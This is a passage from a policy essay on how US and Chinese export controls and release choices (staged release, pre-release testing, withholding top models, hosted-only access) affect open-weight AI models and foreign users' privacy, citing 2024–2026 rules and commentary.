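American governments have repeatedly considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models anywhere in the world. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 33 times the rough estimate for gpt-oss-120b given earlier. The department exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed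 by those models," as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*.

This exemption gave developers a reason to publish their weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called open release a possible "escape hatch" for countries that trained models on American-controlled chips. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have exempted some closed models as well.

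In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the department announced that it would withdraw it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the department never enforced it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards, and let each developer decide whether to publish. When OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, Michael Kratsios wrote that the administration wanted the United States to lead in open models and export them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

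In 2026 the government grew more concerned about what the strongest models could do. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls it "not-so 'voluntary'", because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used such controls on Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreigner could have access to two of the company's strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).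 The department had removed the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have taken the models away from anyone who had downloaded them. But according to an article in Lawfare, the order caused a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open weights to its customers. After a government cuts off foreign users once, others prepare for it to happen again, and its companies no longer have records of the activity of those who switch to their own servers.

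As of early December 2026, American developers still do not seem to need a licence to publish weights. But a company about to publish a very powerful model would be wise to accept the voluntary review, given what happened to Anthropic.

### Why export controls fit published weights poorly

An exporter usually applies for a licence to send a particular item to a particular customer, but a developer who posts weights on Hugging Face has no customer to name. If the developer had to check everyone who downloaded the files and stop them from passing copies on, the release would no longer be open. American export rules also generally exclude technology that a company has published for anyone to use.

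Hosted models fit the law badly for a different reason. Their weights normally stay on American servers, so only access to the models crosses the border, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the Commerce Department had a sound legal basis for treating Anthropic's models as exports. An order against a hosted model still works in practice, because the company can turn the model off.

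Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints." The clearest one is just before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. A government could require a licence then, but in the United States this might amount to requiring permission to speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

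Governments can also restrict access to computing power. The Commerce Department's November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. The rule could make it harder for Moonshot to train the successor to Kimi K3 on rented chips, but it would not affect a French company that already has K3's weights and the servers to run them.

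A state can also control what a developer does after a release, such as installing the model for foreign customers, training it on their data or giving them newer versions. These controls most affect customers who depend on the developer's help, and do not affect someone who downloads a finished model and never contacts the developer.

An article in Just Security concludes that export controls on open models would probably be "porous and ineffective", and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. The conclusion about export controls seems right for controls that begin after publication. Requiring a licence before publication could keep one country's model private, but foreign users could still download another country's.

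### China's draft export controls

In a speech on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and sharing, and to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points to the second request and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Many observers took the speech as a firm endorsement of open weights.

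China's commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, Reuters reported on 7 July. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later that month the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

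Chinese scholars had been proposing ways to divide models by risk. At a roundtable held by a Supreme People's Court body in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic open models, while frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. They would generally not publish technology that bears directly on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons, and would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that has one.

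On 16 October the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft prohibits a few technologies outright, such as those for generating malicious code with AI. 商务部 explained in a question-and-answer statement the same day that the rules for restricted models depend on how the developer supplies them.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Draft export rule | Who receives the prompts |
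|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not covered | The host, often the developer |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered | The user |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required | The customer |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | The developer |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence | Whoever runs the weights |

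The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry says developers should basically be able to export new open-source releases as soon as they file. The draft is therefore far from a ban on open weights, but it would require developers to file with the ministry before publication, and officials could later make the licence harder to get.

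The draft would be hardest on a foreign company that wants a private copy of a restricted, unpublished model. The company could use the same model through an API without an export licence, although its prompts might then go to China. An intelligence agency would welcome that, but it probably wasn't the draft's purpose. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and using a model through an API doesn't move it.

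Until the final list takes effect, developers must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. On the form, they must give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These questions make sense for a private sale, but a public release has no list of recipients. Beijing can learn from the registration that a release is coming, but not who will download the model.

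DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October, according to 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), which carried an article from an account linked to state television. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says the registrations covered both open releases and licensing for overseas use. People abroad could already use DeepSeek's models, so little changed for them.

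### Choosing how much to release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that policy should not treat "open" and "closed" as the only choices. Four common options would differ considerably in what they let the state see and what they let foreign users keep private.

| Option | What the state could see | What foreign users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Prompts from people who use the hosted version before the weights come out | Privacy during the delay, unless they wait |
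| Testing before release | The model and its weaknesses, but no prompts | No privacy directly |
| Withholding the strongest models | Prompts from people who need those models | The choice of running the best model privately |
| Hosted access only | Prompts from everyone who uses the developer's service | The choice of running any new model privately |

The second column assumes that the state can legally demand the developer's records. A developer could limit the exposure by storing as little as possible.

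Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. If a developer launched a new flagship every 120 days with the same delay, its newest model would be available only as a hosted service about 9% of the time. A 90-day delay would raise this to 75%. The longer delay would give the developer more time to find problems and withdraw the model, but many companies would get used to the hosted version and might never switch to the open weights.

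Testing before release would reduce foreign users' privacy the least. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Foreign users would benefit too if the tests made the models harder to hijack.

But they would have to trust the government doing the testing. Testers who found a new way to hijack agents built on a model could tell the developer or quietly pass it to an intelligence agency. Publishing the test results and letting outsiders examine the model would reduce this danger but not remove it. The tests can also miss things. CNAS warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, a government may approve an open model that then spreads worldwide.

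Some Chinese companies already withhold their strongest models for commercial reasons. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but offers Qwen 3 Max only through its API, while ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while the company's managers cared more about API revenue.

The firm in Lyon could probably write its bids with an older open model. A laboratory designing a jet engine might need the strongest one, and its prompts would interest a spy much more than most people's. A state that withheld only the best models could therefore give its intelligence agency some of the most valuable records while the developer's other releases kept spreading its technology.

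Limiting developers to hosted access would give the state the most control, but only over users who kept using those developers' models. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing new weights while China did not, a company that insisted on self-hosting could switch to Qwen. American agencies would not gain access to the company's prompts, and the United States would lose the influence that comes from supplying its model. An August 2026 article in Just Security makes a similar argument about export controls in general, saying they can no longer determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world.

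The loss of privacy would be much greater if every leading country closed its models. Companies could keep running the weights they already had, but those models would fall further behind each year. Eventually, many companies would have to choose between sending their secrets to a host and using a much worse model.
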